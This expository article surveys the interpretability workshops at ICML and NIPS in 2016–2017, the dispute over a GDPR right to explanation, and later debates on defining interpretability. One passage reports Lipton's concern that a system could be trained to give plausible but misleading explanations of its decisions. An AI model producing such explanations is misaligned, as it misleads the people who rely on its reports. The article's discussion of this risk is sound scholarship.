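# Interpretability workshops at ICML and NIPS, 2016–2017, and their links with AI safety

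## The four meetings and why they were held

Interpretability in machine learning is the degree to which a person can understand a learned model or its outputs. Researchers have never agreed on exactly what that requires. Between June 2016 and December 2017 they argued about it at four meetings attached to two of the field's largest academic conferences. Two were editions of the Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI), at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The other two, a workshop in 2016 and a symposium in 2017, took place at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (abbreviated NIPS until 2018 and NeurIPS since). Most participants were thinking of present-day uses, such as a hospital checking a risk model before relying on it. A few worked on AI safety, and one of them argued at the 2017 symposium that interpretability should help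 people control far more capable systems in future.

### Models, tests and black boxes

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that a computer fits to examples. Suppose a hospital wants to know which patients are likely to return within thirty days of discharge. Its analysts collect past patients' records and outcomes, and an algorithm trains the model by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs come close to the known outcomes. A model can match its training records simply by memorising them, so the analysts set some records aside and measure the model on those, which is called a held-out test. These records usually come from the same source as the rest, so a good score is only weak evidence that the model will work at another hospital or in a later year.

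A person can read some models directly. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so the weight on age shows how much each extra year raises the predicted risk. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of such sums, with a non-linear step after each layer. Deep learning uses networks with many layers, which can have millions of parameters, none of which has a meaning on its own that a doctor could check. Researchers call such a model a black box because people can observe its predictions but cannot follow its workings. A large ensemble, which combines the predictions of hundreds of small models, is a black box for much the same reason.

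As black-box models spread, so did work on understanding them, but the terms used in that work remained unclear. About a year after the last of the four meetings, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues complained in *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) of "considerable confusion about the notion of interpretability" and found it unclear how the many proposed methods related to one another.

"Safety" also had two meanings at these conferences. Near-term safety means preventing harm from systems in use or soon to be, such as medical models and self-driving cars. Long-term safety concerns future, much more capable systems that may pursue goals their designers did not intend. The Future of Life Institute's *Deep Safety* (2017), an attendee's account of NIPS 2017, used this division and placed the interpretability symposium on the near-term side.

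### How a workshop differs from the main conference

Computer scientists publish much of their leading work at conferences rather than in journals. For the main track of ICML or NIPS, authors submit anonymous full-length papers, several reviewers score each one, and the programme committee accepts roughly a quarter. A main-track paper counts as a publication, as a journal article does in other sciences. ICML 2016 followed the usual schedule of one day of tutorials, three days of main sessions, and then two days of workshops.

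For a workshop, by contrast, a few researchers propose a topic, and if the conference accepts the proposal, they choose the speakers, call for short papers and select among them. Workshop papers are easier to get accepted and carry less prestige, but people can present unfinished work or argue for a view without having a new result. The organisers of a workshop on autonomous vehicles, held on the same day as WHI 2017, explicitly asked for position papers, which argue a case. The organisers of the 2017 NIPS symposium went further and invited perspectives for or against interpretability in general. They asked for extended abstracts of two to four pages, did not require anonymity, and promised an answer within about a week of the deadline. Reviewers can't examine a paper very thoroughly in a week, so a claim from one of these meetings deserves less trust than the same claim in a main-track paper.

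A NIPS symposium had features of both formats. The organisers still chose their own programme, but NIPS ran only a handful of symposia at the same time, on the day before the workshops began, so organisers could hope for a large and mixed audience. Workshops had far more competition, and the 2016 NIPS workshop was one of 28 on its day.

### The meetings

| Meeting | Date and place | Organisers | Speakers and panels | Papers listed |
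|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHI 2016 (ICML) | 23 June 2016, New York | Been Kim, Dmitry Malioutov, Kush Varshney | Invited: Susan Athey, Rich Caruana, Jacob Feldman, Percy Liang, Hanna Wallach | 24 |
| Interpretable Machine Learning for Complex Systems (NIPS workshop) | 9 December 2016, Barcelona | Andrew Gordon Wilson, Been Kim, William Herlands | Talks: Honglak Lee, Finale Doshi-Velez, Rich Caruana, Maya Gupta, Jonathan Pillow, Saleema Amershi. Closing panel on future directions | 31 |
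| WHI 2017 (ICML) | 10 August 2017, Sydney | Been Kim, Dmitry Malioutov, Kush Varshney, Adrian Weller | Invited: David Sontag, Tony Jebara, Pang Wei Koh. Panel: Jebara, Bernhard Schölkopf, Kim, Varshney; moderator Weller | 9 |
| Interpretable Machine Learning (NIPS symposium) | 7 December 2017, Long Beach | Andrew Gordon Wilson, Jason Yosinski, Patrice Simard, Rich Caruana, William Herlands | Panel: Hanna Wallach, Kiri Wagstaff, Suchi Saria, Bolei Zhou, Zachary Lipton; moderator Caruana. Debate: Yann LeCun, Simard, Caruana | 25 |

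The paper counts are not equally reliable. Three come from online indexes compiled by the organisers, and the Barcelona count comes from a list on the blog Nuit Blanche, *#NIPS2016* (2016). The New York index, *Proceedings of the 2016 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2016), has 24 entries, but a note on one of them says it was presented at a different ICML workshop, on machine learning for social good, so 23 may be more accurate. The Sydney count of nine is reliable because the index by Kim, Malioutov and colleagues (2017), in *Proceedings of the 2017 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning*, matches the nine contributed talks in the day's schedule. For Long Beach, authors could choose whether to appear in the proceedings, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), so 25 is a minimum. Some of these papers were early versions of work that later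 passed full review. *Predict Responsibly*, from the Long Beach list, was accepted to the main programme of the same conference a year later.

WHI began as one of twelve workshops on a Thursday in New York. Kim was then at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and Malioutov and Varshney were at IBM. Their announcement, in ICML's *All workshops at a glance* (2016), covered both models that people can interpret and methods for interpreting black boxes after training. They wrote that the workshop was timely because researchers were starting to build interpretable models at scale, using the same advances in large-scale optimisation and Bayesian inference that had made black-box learning possible. Guests from outside the field included Athey, an economist, and Feldman, a psychologist who had studied how people learn concepts. One of the papers, by Zachary Lipton, was about the many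 meanings of "interpretability".

The Barcelona workshop had a more scientific motive, which had little to do with trust in single decisions. In the workshop book of NIPS (2016), its organisers wrote of learning structure that gives "new fundamental insights into the data", and used the example of a model that predicts crime. The predictions might be useful by themselves, but someone who understood what the model had learned could find out what drives crime and design better policy, or build a better model.

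The talks that day covered very different kinds of work under the word "interpretability". Lee, of the University of Michigan, wanted neural networks to separate the factors that make up an image, such as an object's pose and the camera's viewpoint. Pillow, a neuroscientist at Princeton, looked for a small set of active regions in brain scans, using a statistical method that assumes the relevant measurements cluster together. Gupta, of Google, built common sense into models as constraints, such as the rule that if two houses are otherwise alike, the predicted price of the larger one should not be lower. She argued that such constraints make a model easier to interpret and debug. Amershi, of Microsoft Research, pointed out that practitioners shape their models mostly through the data they feed in, and presented tools for that work. Caruana spoke about readable models for hospitals. Doshi-Velez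 complained that asking for "interpretability" was as vague as asking for "good predictions", and proposed breaking it into objectives that researchers could test.

The papers were just as mixed. Several proposed ways to explain a black box's individual predictions, for instance by marking the parts of a photograph that most affected a network's answer. One was about learning if-then rules for treating asthma. Others, such as a survey of how a network's depth affects the range of functions it can express, had only a loose connection to human understanding. One of the two best-paper awards went to Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who showed that several existing ways of scoring how much each input contributed to a prediction were versions of a single scheme. At WHI 2017 they showed that the scoring methods then in use for ensembles of decision trees could lower an input's score when the model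 was changed to rely on it more, which gave people who relied on those scores reason to recheck them.

WHI 2017 was smaller. ICML's *Workshop Program* (2017) lists topics from rule learning to the psychology of concepts, and the workshop's organisers had added the problem of "quantifying and axiomatizing interpretability". Jebara, of Netflix, connected interpretability to causality. A model can predict well while a company only observes its customers, then fail once the company acts, because the patterns it learned were not causal. He said Netflix had turned to causal models for messaging and marketing, and that these were sometimes simpler because they left out spurious patterns that a purely predictive model would keep. Weller warned in his talk that transparency does harm in some settings.

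For the Long Beach symposium, Wilson and Herlands reused much of their Barcelona text, including the crime example, and added a passage about self-driving cars. According to NIPS's *Interpretable Machine Learning*, "straightforward black-box models will not suffice" for making such cars safe, because engineers need ways to understand rare but serious mistakes. They also added "Safe AI" to the list of fields with a stake in the subject. The addition is brief and its example is near-term, but the Barcelona text, from a year earlier, did not mention safety.

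The symposium started at two in the afternoon and ran into the evening. The organisers planned a moderated debate on topics chosen in advance, with arguments on each side and a chance to question each one. They also launched an Explainability in Machine Learning Challenge, which would create new benchmarks to encourage interpretable learning algorithms. This was very probably the "Explainable machine learning challenge" that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, hosted. *TIP* (2017), a paper on comparing the interpretability of different procedures, lists the FICO challenge in its references with the date 2018.

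The people on the programmes overlapped a good deal. Kim helped to organise three of the four meetings, and Caruana spoke at two and co-organised a third. Other workshops covered the subject too. On the day of the first WHI, ICML also hosted a workshop on visualising deep networks. *2016 Workshop on Visualization for Deep Learning* (2016) lists Chris Olah of Google among the invited speakers. NIPS 2017 had at least two further workshops on interpretability in the days after the symposium. WHI continued and reached its fifth edition in 2020.

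### What drew people to the subject

By 2016, deep learning had led on accuracy in object recognition, speech and language for several years, and all four groups of organisers began from that fact. The WHI organisers were concerned with people who make consequential decisions and increasingly had predictive models to help them, such as doctors choosing a treatment, judges deciding on a prison sentence and executives deciding to enter a market. They wrote that the black-box nature of the most accurate methods "offers little comfort" to these people. Lending raised the same difficulty, since a bank may have to explain why it turned down an applicant.

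Governments also encouraged work on interpretability. In August 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, invited proposals for its Explainable Artificial Intelligence programme, and the teams it funded started work in 2017. In Europe the pressure came from data-protection law, and a paper on this law from the first WHI was influential well beyond the workshop.

### The dispute over a "right to explanation"

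The European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016, to apply from May 2018. Two months after its adoption, Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, told the WHI audience that the law would restrict automated decisions that significantly affect people and would "effectively create" a right for a person to ask for an explanation of an algorithmic decision about them. They expected large difficulties for industry but saw an opening for computer scientists to design algorithms that could be explained and did not discriminate. On this reading, companies would soon have a legal need for interpretability research, which would explain why the paper appealed to researchers in the field.

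Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi, also at Oxford, replied in a 2017 article, *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They distinguished a general explanation of how a system works, which a company could give before the system decides anything, from a later explanation of why the system reached a particular decision about a particular person. They argued that the regulation requires at most the general explanation.

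Much of their case rests on where the word "explanation" appears. *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) describes Article 22, which covers automated decisions, as mainly a right to stop such processing unless a human reviews the decision. The article's third paragraph lists the minimum safeguards a company must offer: human intervention, a chance for the person to give their point of view, and a way to contest the decision. Explanation is not on that list. Recital 71, part of the preamble, repeats the safeguards and adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached", but recitals only help courts interpret a law and are not binding on their own. *Enslaving the Algorithm* calls the result a "strange mishmash of texts" and concludes that nobody can firmly say it mandates explanations, and that member states may read it differently. Article 22 also has exceptions, including for decisions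 that are needed for a contract or authorised by law.

The other side had a better text in Article 15(1)(h), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions and about the likely consequences. A table of the European rules in *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) interprets this as covering the model's internal logic and lists no restriction on its scope. *Explainability in AI Policies* (2023) reports that some experts found these provisions a workable framework for explainable decisions, while others thought them too vague to apply.

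In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case in which an Austrian mobile-phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that Article 15(1)(h) entitles such a person to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach the result, and that handing over a complex formula does not count as an explanation. On the central point, the law is now closer to Goodman and Flaxman's view than to their critics'. But the critics were right that the text did not settle the matter in 2016, and it is still hard to say how a company could meet this duty with a deep network.

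The day after the Long Beach symposium, NIPS hosted a workshop on interpretable learning where safety is critical, with its own call for papers, *Transparent and Interpretable Machine Learning in Safety Critical Environments* (2017). According to the workshop's website, *timl nips2017* (2017), the GDPR's article on automated decisions establishes citizens' right to an explanation, which could endanger the use of any method people cannot understand. This is the strong reading of the GDPR, and it relies on the one article whose list of safeguards omits explanation. Some researchers evidently still argued for interpretability in this way despite the doubts that Wachter and her colleagues had raised.

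### Where the participants split

A legal duty to explain would still leave open what a good explanation is, and people at the four meetings disagreed about that from the start. They disagreed about whether "interpretability" is one property of a model or several largely unrelated ones, and whether researchers can define it by what people use it for and then measure it, or can only recognize it when they see it. Another question was whether engineers should build models that a person can read when a decision matters, or may keep the black box and add an explanation afterwards, and how anyone could check that the explanation matches what the model computes. At Long Beach, LeCun and Caruana debated whether a model that does well in careful tests needs to be interpretable at all. The few people who worried about long-term safety also asked whether methods made for doctors and loan officers could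 be of any use with a system more capable than the people inspecting it.

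## The view that interpretability has no single meaning

Machine-learning researchers often claimed that linear models are preferable to deep networks because people can interpret them. Lipton examined this claim in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), which he presented at the first WHI. He needed to know what "interpretable" meant to judge the claim, but the papers he read seldom defined the term.

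### The argument

Researchers kept calling their models interpretable without defining the word. Lipton thought that either everyone agreed on the meaning and nobody had written it down, or there was no agreed meaning and the claims only looked scientific. To find out which, he compared researchers' reasons for wanting interpretability and the model properties they thought provided it. These varied widely and some conflicted, whereas a shared definition should have made them similar, so he concluded that the word covers several distinct ideas.

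A claim to interpretability therefore means little until its author says which of those ideas they mean. Authors can show some form of transparency directly from the model, but if they offer explanations after training, they have to say what the explanations are for and give evidence that they serve that purpose.

The variety of motives is the weaker evidence for this argument. People want money for many reasons, but money is still one thing, so a variety of motives doesn't prove that a word is ambiguous. The variety of properties is much better evidence, because a model can have one of them and lack another.

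### Five motives

Researchers most readily cited trust as their motive for seeking interpretability, and Lipton asked what they meant by it. If trust is confidence that a model predicts accurately, a good test score is enough and interpretability adds nothing. Some people may feel more at ease with a model they understand. Others may mean that they are willing to hand over control, and then it matters which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many. People lose nothing by relying on a model that errs only where they also err, but they need to supervise one that fails on cases they find easy. Police planners might trust a model to forecast crime accurately but not to account for racial bias in its data, or for the way its own forecasts send more officers to the same neighbourhoods.

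Another motive for interpretability was to learn about causes. A simple regression may show a strong association between smoking and lung cancer, and researchers hope that interpreting such a model will suggest hypotheses for experiments. But models are trained only to predict well, and an unobserved factor could always cause both of the associated variables.

Lipton used "transferability" to mean the hope that a model will keep working when conditions change, as a person's skills usually do. Testing on held-out data can't establish this. His examples included a pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk, and credit scores. FICO trained its credit models with logistic regression, a type of linear model, and gave interpretability as a reason. Borrowers still gamed their scores by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount, which improved their debt ratio but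 not their ability to repay.

Another goal is informativeness, which means giving people information they can use. A doctoral student who asks her adviser where to submit a paper learns little if he gives only the name of a conference, because she cannot combine it with what she already knows. A diagnostic model might help a doctor by pointing to similar past patients, even if she learned nothing about how the model works.

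The last motive was fair and ethical decision-making. Courts already used predictions of whether a defendant would reoffend, and an accuracy figure offers little assurance that such predictions do not discriminate by race. Lipton cited Goodman and Flaxman's right to explanation, but he thought it was just as important that people be able to contest a decision. An explanation helps with that only if it contains claims that someone could show to be false, and if the decision can be changed when they are. He found almost no published research on this. Article 22 of the GDPR does list contesting a decision among its safeguards, so the gap was more awkward for the field than the dispute over the word "explanation".

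He did find something that the different demands for interpretability have in common. The usual ways of scoring a model need only its predictions and the correct answers, so people who have that score and still ask for an interpretation must want something it doesn't measure. An employer who automates hiring, for example, wants productive staff but also has to act ethically and legally, and only productivity is easy to turn into a number for an algorithm to maximise. On this account, people demand interpretability when the training objective differs from what matters in using the model. Doshi-Velez and Kim soon built on a similar idea when they proposed to define interpretability by its uses.

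### Three forms of transparency

Lipton sorted the properties that researchers thought made a model interpretable into two groups. Properties in the first group, which he called transparency, help a person see how the model works. The second group consists of explanations that people extract after training. He further divided transparency by what the person understands.

*Simulatability* concerns the model as a whole. In the strictest sense, a person should be able to take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation to the prediction in a reasonable time. A linear model with five inputs easily meets this standard. A decision tree, which sorts patients by a series of yes-or-no questions, may or may not meet it, depending on whether the person has to grasp the whole tree or only follow one path. A tree ten questions deep can have 1,024 end points, but any one patient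 passes through only ten questions. What counts as a reasonable time is also subjective, though Lipton thought human limits would keep the disagreement within a few orders of magnitude.

*Decomposability* requires each part of a model (each input, parameter and calculation) to have an intuitive explanation. For example, one branch of a decision tree might stand for all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. This rules out models with obscure inputs. Lipton warned against reading too much into the parts even when the inputs are plain. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity, presumably because people at high risk are more likely to get the vaccine. Someone who looked only at a positive weight could wrongly conclude that the vaccine causes flu.

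*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will reach a single best solution, even on new data, which is reassuring if a company plans to retrain the model automatically. In 2016, nobody could guarantee this for deep networks, although their training methods worked well in practice.

### Explanations after training

Post-hoc explanations can be useful without showing how a model works, and researchers can add them to a black box without making it less accurate. Lipton described four types:

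- **Text.** In one system, a model learned to play a game while another learned to put its strategy into words. The second model trained on explanations that human players had given, so its sentences could sound right without describing what the first model was doing.
- **Visualisation.** Google researchers altered pictures so as to strengthen the response of chosen nodes in an image network. Dog faces appeared all over some of the pictures, probably because the network had trained on so many photographs of animals.
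- **Local explanations.** These cover a single prediction. A saliency map marks the parts of an image where a small change would most affect the output. Another method fits a small linear model to the black box's behaviour near one input. Lipton pointed out that moving a single pixel may produce a very different saliency map, so a map is poor evidence of what the network does in general.
- **Examples.** A model might support its diagnosis of a malignant tumour by showing other tumours that it represents in a similar way. Doctors argue from earlier cases too.

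His main worry about all of these was that people might choose explanations for how well they satisfy the audience. A developer could then, deliberately or not, train a system to produce plausible but misleading explanations. He compared this to American college admissions, where journalists and social scientists had shown that decisions credited to an applicant's "leadership" or "originality" were sometimes really due to racial or gender discrimination. The warning applies most strongly to text explanations trained to imitate people, because that training does not check the explanation against the decision.

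### A linear model, a small network and a doctor

Once these notions are separated, a linear model can be less interpretable than a neural network in the sense that a person needs longer to calculate its prediction by hand. Suppose a hospital has one model of each kind for predicting which patients will return within thirty days. The linear model uses 5,000 features engineered from the raw records, such as the steepest fall in a patient's sodium level over any six hours divided by the average on the ward. The neural network takes ten ordinary measurements, passes them to five inner units and combines the results into a score. It has 61 parameters, made up of 50 weights leading into those units, 5 leading out and 6 constants. If a person with a calculator needs five seconds for each multiplication, one patient takes about seven hours with the linear model and about five minutes with the network.

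| Notion | Linear model, 5,000 engineered features | Small neural network, 10 plain inputs | Experienced doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | No | Yes | No |
| Decomposability | Mostly no: many inputs have no plain meaning | In part: the inputs have a meaning, the inner units may not | No |
| Algorithmic transparency | Yes, with a suitable penalty on large weights if features outnumber patients | No: training can end in different places | No |
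| Explanation in words | Only with an added technique | Only with an added technique | Yes, though perhaps not a true account of how she decided |
| Explanation by similar cases | Possible, from the engineered features | Possible, from the values of the inner units | Yes |

The linear model is clearly better only on algorithmic transparency. This example favours the network. A linear model with ten plain inputs would do better than either model here, and a network with millions of parameters would fail on simulatability far more badly than a linear model with 5,000 features does. But engineers do face the trade-off, because deep networks usually work on raw or lightly processed data, while linear models often need heavy feature engineering to keep up. In Lipton's own work on hospital records, linear models approached the accuracy of a recurrent network, which reads measurements in sequence,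 only when he gave up decomposability. So "linear models are interpretable" is true of small models with plain inputs, but people often say it about large models with heavily engineered inputs. Lipton granted that linear models had the better record in studying the natural world, though he knew of no theoretical reason for it.

A doctor fails every test of transparency, yet people commonly call human decision-makers interpretable because they can explain their decisions. Lipton took this as a sign that the word "interpretable" covers two incompatible ideas. If explaining a decision afterwards is enough, a black-box model can also be interpretable, but if transparency is required, the doctor is not. He added that people may make decisions through one process and explain them through another.

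He also warned that transparency can conflict with wider aims. Some arguments against black boxes would rule out any system that matched human ability on a complex task, and a hospital that insists on readable models to win over its doctors might end up with worse care. He wanted people to make sure they had a better reason for demanding transparency than institutional prejudice against new methods.

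### "The doctor just won't accept that!"

Lipton returned to the subject eighteen months later at the Long Beach symposium. The title of his paper, *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (Lipton, 2017), comes from an invented researcher who calls for interpretable models because no doctor will accept a cancer diagnosis based only on a neural network's output. Lipton shared the unease behind such calls but didn't think they were enough to found a field on.

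He complained that advocates had produced solutions before anyone had worked out the questions. Some offered an attractive picture as proof that a model was interpretable. Many blamed neural networks for faults found in all supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. Linear models also can't separate essential correlations from accidental ones, and they don't account for fairness either. Advocates also didn't ask whether any technique could meet the demand for interpretability. If borrowers want whatever decides on their loan to understand what a loan is, no explanation method will give a supervised model that understanding.

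The detractors argued that society trusts people with every important decision although nobody can interpret a human brain, so there is no reason to ask more of machines. Lipton replied that everyone in the room could explain why they had submitted a paper and how they had expected that to get them to California. People who say that humans can't explain their actions still ask others to explain theirs. Human explanations may be dishonest or incomplete, but they draw on a broad knowledge of how society and the physical world work, which is part of what people mean by an explanation.

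This argument works against anyone who holds that human explanations are worthless, but less well against a more careful critic, who says only that they are unreliable evidence of how a person decided. Lipton had said nearly the same in 2016. If the careful critic is right, anyone who demands that a machine's explanation match its computation is still holding the machine to a stricter standard than people meet, and needs to give a reason.

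He thought both sides made the mistake of not defining interpretability. A linear model, for example, is interpretable in the sense of being simple. An added technique may be able to explain its outputs in words, but the model certainly can't be used to tell which things in the world its predictions depend on. He wrote that the answers for a human decision-maker are "nearly opposite" on these three points.

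The paper advised researchers to ask stakeholders, such as the doctors, lenders and patients in whose name they called for interpretability, what they wanted. Few had done so. Engineers can build a machine that sorts ripe fruit from unripe without knowing much about the fruit trade, because everyone agrees on the task. Interpretability had no agreed task, so he considered it risky for researchers to work alone. He contrasted them with the policy world, where a workshop at New York University's law school had brought together people from medicine, journalism, policing and lending. He also blamed academic incentives, since technical conferences published algorithms that claimed to be interpretable but not papers that questioned the basis of such claims. All this was his own impression, and he gave no figures for how often researchers consulted anybody. The advice was sound, but stakeholders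 may want different things, and asking them does not settle whose wishes should count.

### Replies

A natural reply is that a family of related notions can guide research well enough. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein observed that board games, card games and ball games have no single feature in common, yet people use the word "game" without trouble. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, allow that the definition of a science can also be a "grab-bag of associations". The five motives, with their common thread, look like such a family, which is good enough for deciding which papers belong at a workshop but not for comparing models. Whether the hospital's linear model is more interpretable than its network depends on which notion one means, and this is the kind of claim for which Lipton asked for a definition.

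Other sciences also began with loose terms. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how neuroscientists started from the broad question of how the brain recognises objects. An early answer pointed to single cells that responded to faces. Later researchers asked narrower questions about what information many cells carry jointly, how it changes from one stage to the next, and whether later stages use it. They made progress without first agreeing on a definition of recognition. But this history also partly supports Lipton. Hu and colleagues tell it as a warning, because finding a cell that responds to faces did not by itself explain how the brain recognises them, and researchers who studied image networks followed much the same path decades later. Neuroscience advanced by replacing its vague question with narrower ones. Soon after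 the symposium, *Machine Learning Interpretability* (Karim, Mishra and colleagues, 2018) had similarly proposed organising the field around specific questions instead of tools.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Moving From Mythos to Diagnostics*, turned this into a procedure. They compare interpretability methods to a doctor's instruments, such as X-rays and heart monitors, which detect specific problems but don't let the doctor "understand" a patient's health in general. They argue that researchers should replace goals like "trust" or "debugging" with a much narrower goal agreed with a user. For example, if a data scientist suspects that an image model detects tennis rackets by looking for a tennis player, the team can choose a method that might expose this and test whether it does. This seems the best of the replies because it gives up the single concept but keeps the research. It also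 accepts nearly all of Lipton's criticism.

Loosely defined research can also be defended by its results. A Stanford blog post, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, credits studies of networks' inner workings with better designs for language and vision models and better ways of steering a model's output. If this is right, such research can be useful. But engineers could recognise these gains by measuring a model's performance, without defining interpretability. That measure doesn't help a patient who wants to know why a model refused her treatment.

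Philosophers have responded to this view in opposite ways. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that four familiar accounts of scientific explanation apply to neural networks as they do to any other phenomenon, and that the confusion came from treating different terms as synonyms. Krishnan (2020) goes further than Lipton in *Against Interpretability* and challenges the general agreement that a "black box problem" exists and matters.

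### Disputes over definitions since 2017

The field is now many times larger, but its basic vocabulary is still unsettled. *GFGE* (2026), which proposes a framework for explanation methods, finds three positions on how interpretability relates to explainability. Some authors think a transparent model can explain its outputs by default, others think explainable models are interpretable but not necessarily the reverse, and a third group uses the words interchangeably. Practitioners seem similarly divided, though the sample is small. In interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 7 of 15 participants considered the terms interchangeable, and most wanted common definitions.

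The newer term "mechanistic interpretability" has also come to have several meanings. It usually refers to attempts to reverse-engineer a network by working out, from its weights and internal values, what procedure it carries out. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the term to Chris Olah, who introduced it in 2020 to distinguish this work from saliency maps, and describes four uses of it. The strictest covers only research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a model, while a broader one covers any study of a model's internals. Some people use the term for the work of a particular community, many of whose members came to the subject through worries about AI risk. Others use it for interpretability research in general.

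The looser uses of the term led to odd classifications. A popular guide to the field classed one technique as mechanistic, though the paper it credited for the technique did not. Probing, in which researchers train a simple model to predict some property from a network's internal values, is older than the term, but *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that people now often class it as mechanistic. The community even returned to saliency-type methods, which the term had been coined to exclude.

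A narrower definition also has a drawback. Some researchers want to reserve the term for explanations that follow the whole causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that this would exclude most early work in the field, including the discovery of induction heads, which account for only one step on that path. Induction heads are components of a language model that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and help predict whatever followed it, so after "ABABA" the model predicts "B".

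By April 2026 the mechanistic interpretability community still had no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description, according to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026). Ayonrinde and Jaburi require an explanation to concern the network itself, refer to real entities inside it, trace a continuous causal chain and make falsifiable predictions. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also requires causal tests, but adds that an explanation must identify particular components that fit together into a circuit. A finding about activity spread across a whole layer might satisfy the first definition but not the second. People also disagree about the word "feature", which may mean a single neuron, a direction in the space of a network's inner values, or a node in a circuit. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) attributes this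 to real disagreement about the level at which people should study networks. If so, using terms more carefully won't resolve it.

The most ambitious attempt at a single definition comes from a group who think the field needs one. In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) called a model interpretable to a user if the two reach the same results from the same inputs, once the model's terms are translated into the user's. This is close to simulatability. Testing every input would be infeasible, since even a ten-by-ten black-and-white image has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰. A few months later, in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) argued that being able to predict a model's outputs was necessary but not sufficient. They also required that the model keep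 only the information its task needs, that its variables mean what the user's words mean, and that it have a form the user can reason about. They list Lipton's paper among earlier efforts that they say gave no way to test for interpretability or design for it.

Yet their definition supports him on linear models and decision trees. A tree that works on individual pixels does not count as interpretable, because a pixel doesn't correspond to any concept the user has. Whether a model is interpretable still depends on the user, as one of their examples shows. Put in medical terms, the example concerns two drugs, with x₁ and x₂ equal to 1 if a patient takes them and 0 if not. Before conversion to a probability, the model's risk score is α(x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂) + β, which is α + β for a patient on exactly one drug and β for a patient on neither or both. A student who can think only in weighted sums has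 to match this with w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. Matching the score for neither drug requires b = β, and matching the scores for one drug requires w₁ = w₂ = α. The student therefore predicts 2α + β for a patient on both drugs, which is wrong unless α is zero. A researcher who can also handle a threshold adds the term −2α·max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) and gets every case right, so the model is interpretable to the researcher but not to the student.

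"Interpretability" still has no single meaning, with or without "mechanistic" in front of it, but some papers now choose a meaning before they use the word. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats the search for the relevant circuit as a separate phase and reserves "mechanistic interpretability" for the phase that follows. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) adopts a broad sense that includes earlier work on language and vision. These two meanings are very different, but a reader can tell which one each paper uses. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) accepts that no universal definition exists and lets each industry's experts draw up a list of constraints, for instance that a price may only rise as some risk factor rises. A model is interpretable if it meets every constraint on the list.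 Lipton asked for this kind of fixed definition in 2016, but customers, whom he would have wanted to involve in 2017, have no part in writing the list.

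## The view that interpretability can be defined by its use and measured

Lipton listed meanings of interpretability and asked researchers to say which one they meant. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed choosing a meaning by working out what people need from a model, then testing whether they get it. They published the paper in February, two months after Doshi-Velez's talk in Barcelona, and covered the same material in a tutorial at ICML that summer.

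Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim defined interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". This definition, adapted from a dictionary, settles little by itself, since "understandable" is about as vague as "interpretable". They admitted that nobody had a formal definition of explanation either, and hoped that experiments would supply working definitions. The words "to a human" matter most, because they mean that researchers have to check interpretability with people.

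Few researchers were carefully checking whether models were interpretable. Some showed that a system was useful in an application and inferred that people must be able to interpret it. Others declared a type of model interpretable, such as a short list of rules, and then looked for the most accurate model of that type. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought both approaches relied on "you'll know it when you see it". They didn't dismiss this entirely, because the people making the judgement are also the people the models are for. But this standard gives no way to compare the interpretability of a linear model that uses few inputs with that of a model that sorts cases by their likeness to a few typical examples.

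### Incompleteness

Like Lipton, Doshi-Velez and Kim began with goals that an accuracy score doesn't measure, such as fairness and safety, citing work on AI safety for the latter. If engineers can state such a goal exactly, they can test for it directly without having to interpret the model. Researchers had already done this for some kinds of privacy and fairness, and their work had flourished without interpretability. Doshi-Velez and Kim argued that the need for explanation comes from *incompleteness*, meaning that the formal problem given to the machine does not fully capture what people want.

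Incompleteness is different from uncertainty. Engineers may not know exactly where a missile is, but they can calculate the likely size of the tracking error and allow for it. They can't do this for a consideration that nobody put into the problem. Doshi-Velez and Kim gave the example of a clinical system that aims to control cholesterol and ignores how likely patients are to keep to the treatment. More patient records would make its cholesterol forecasts more precise, but they wouldn't reveal that the goal was too narrow. A doctor might notice this if the system's reasons didn't mention side effects or the number of daily pills.

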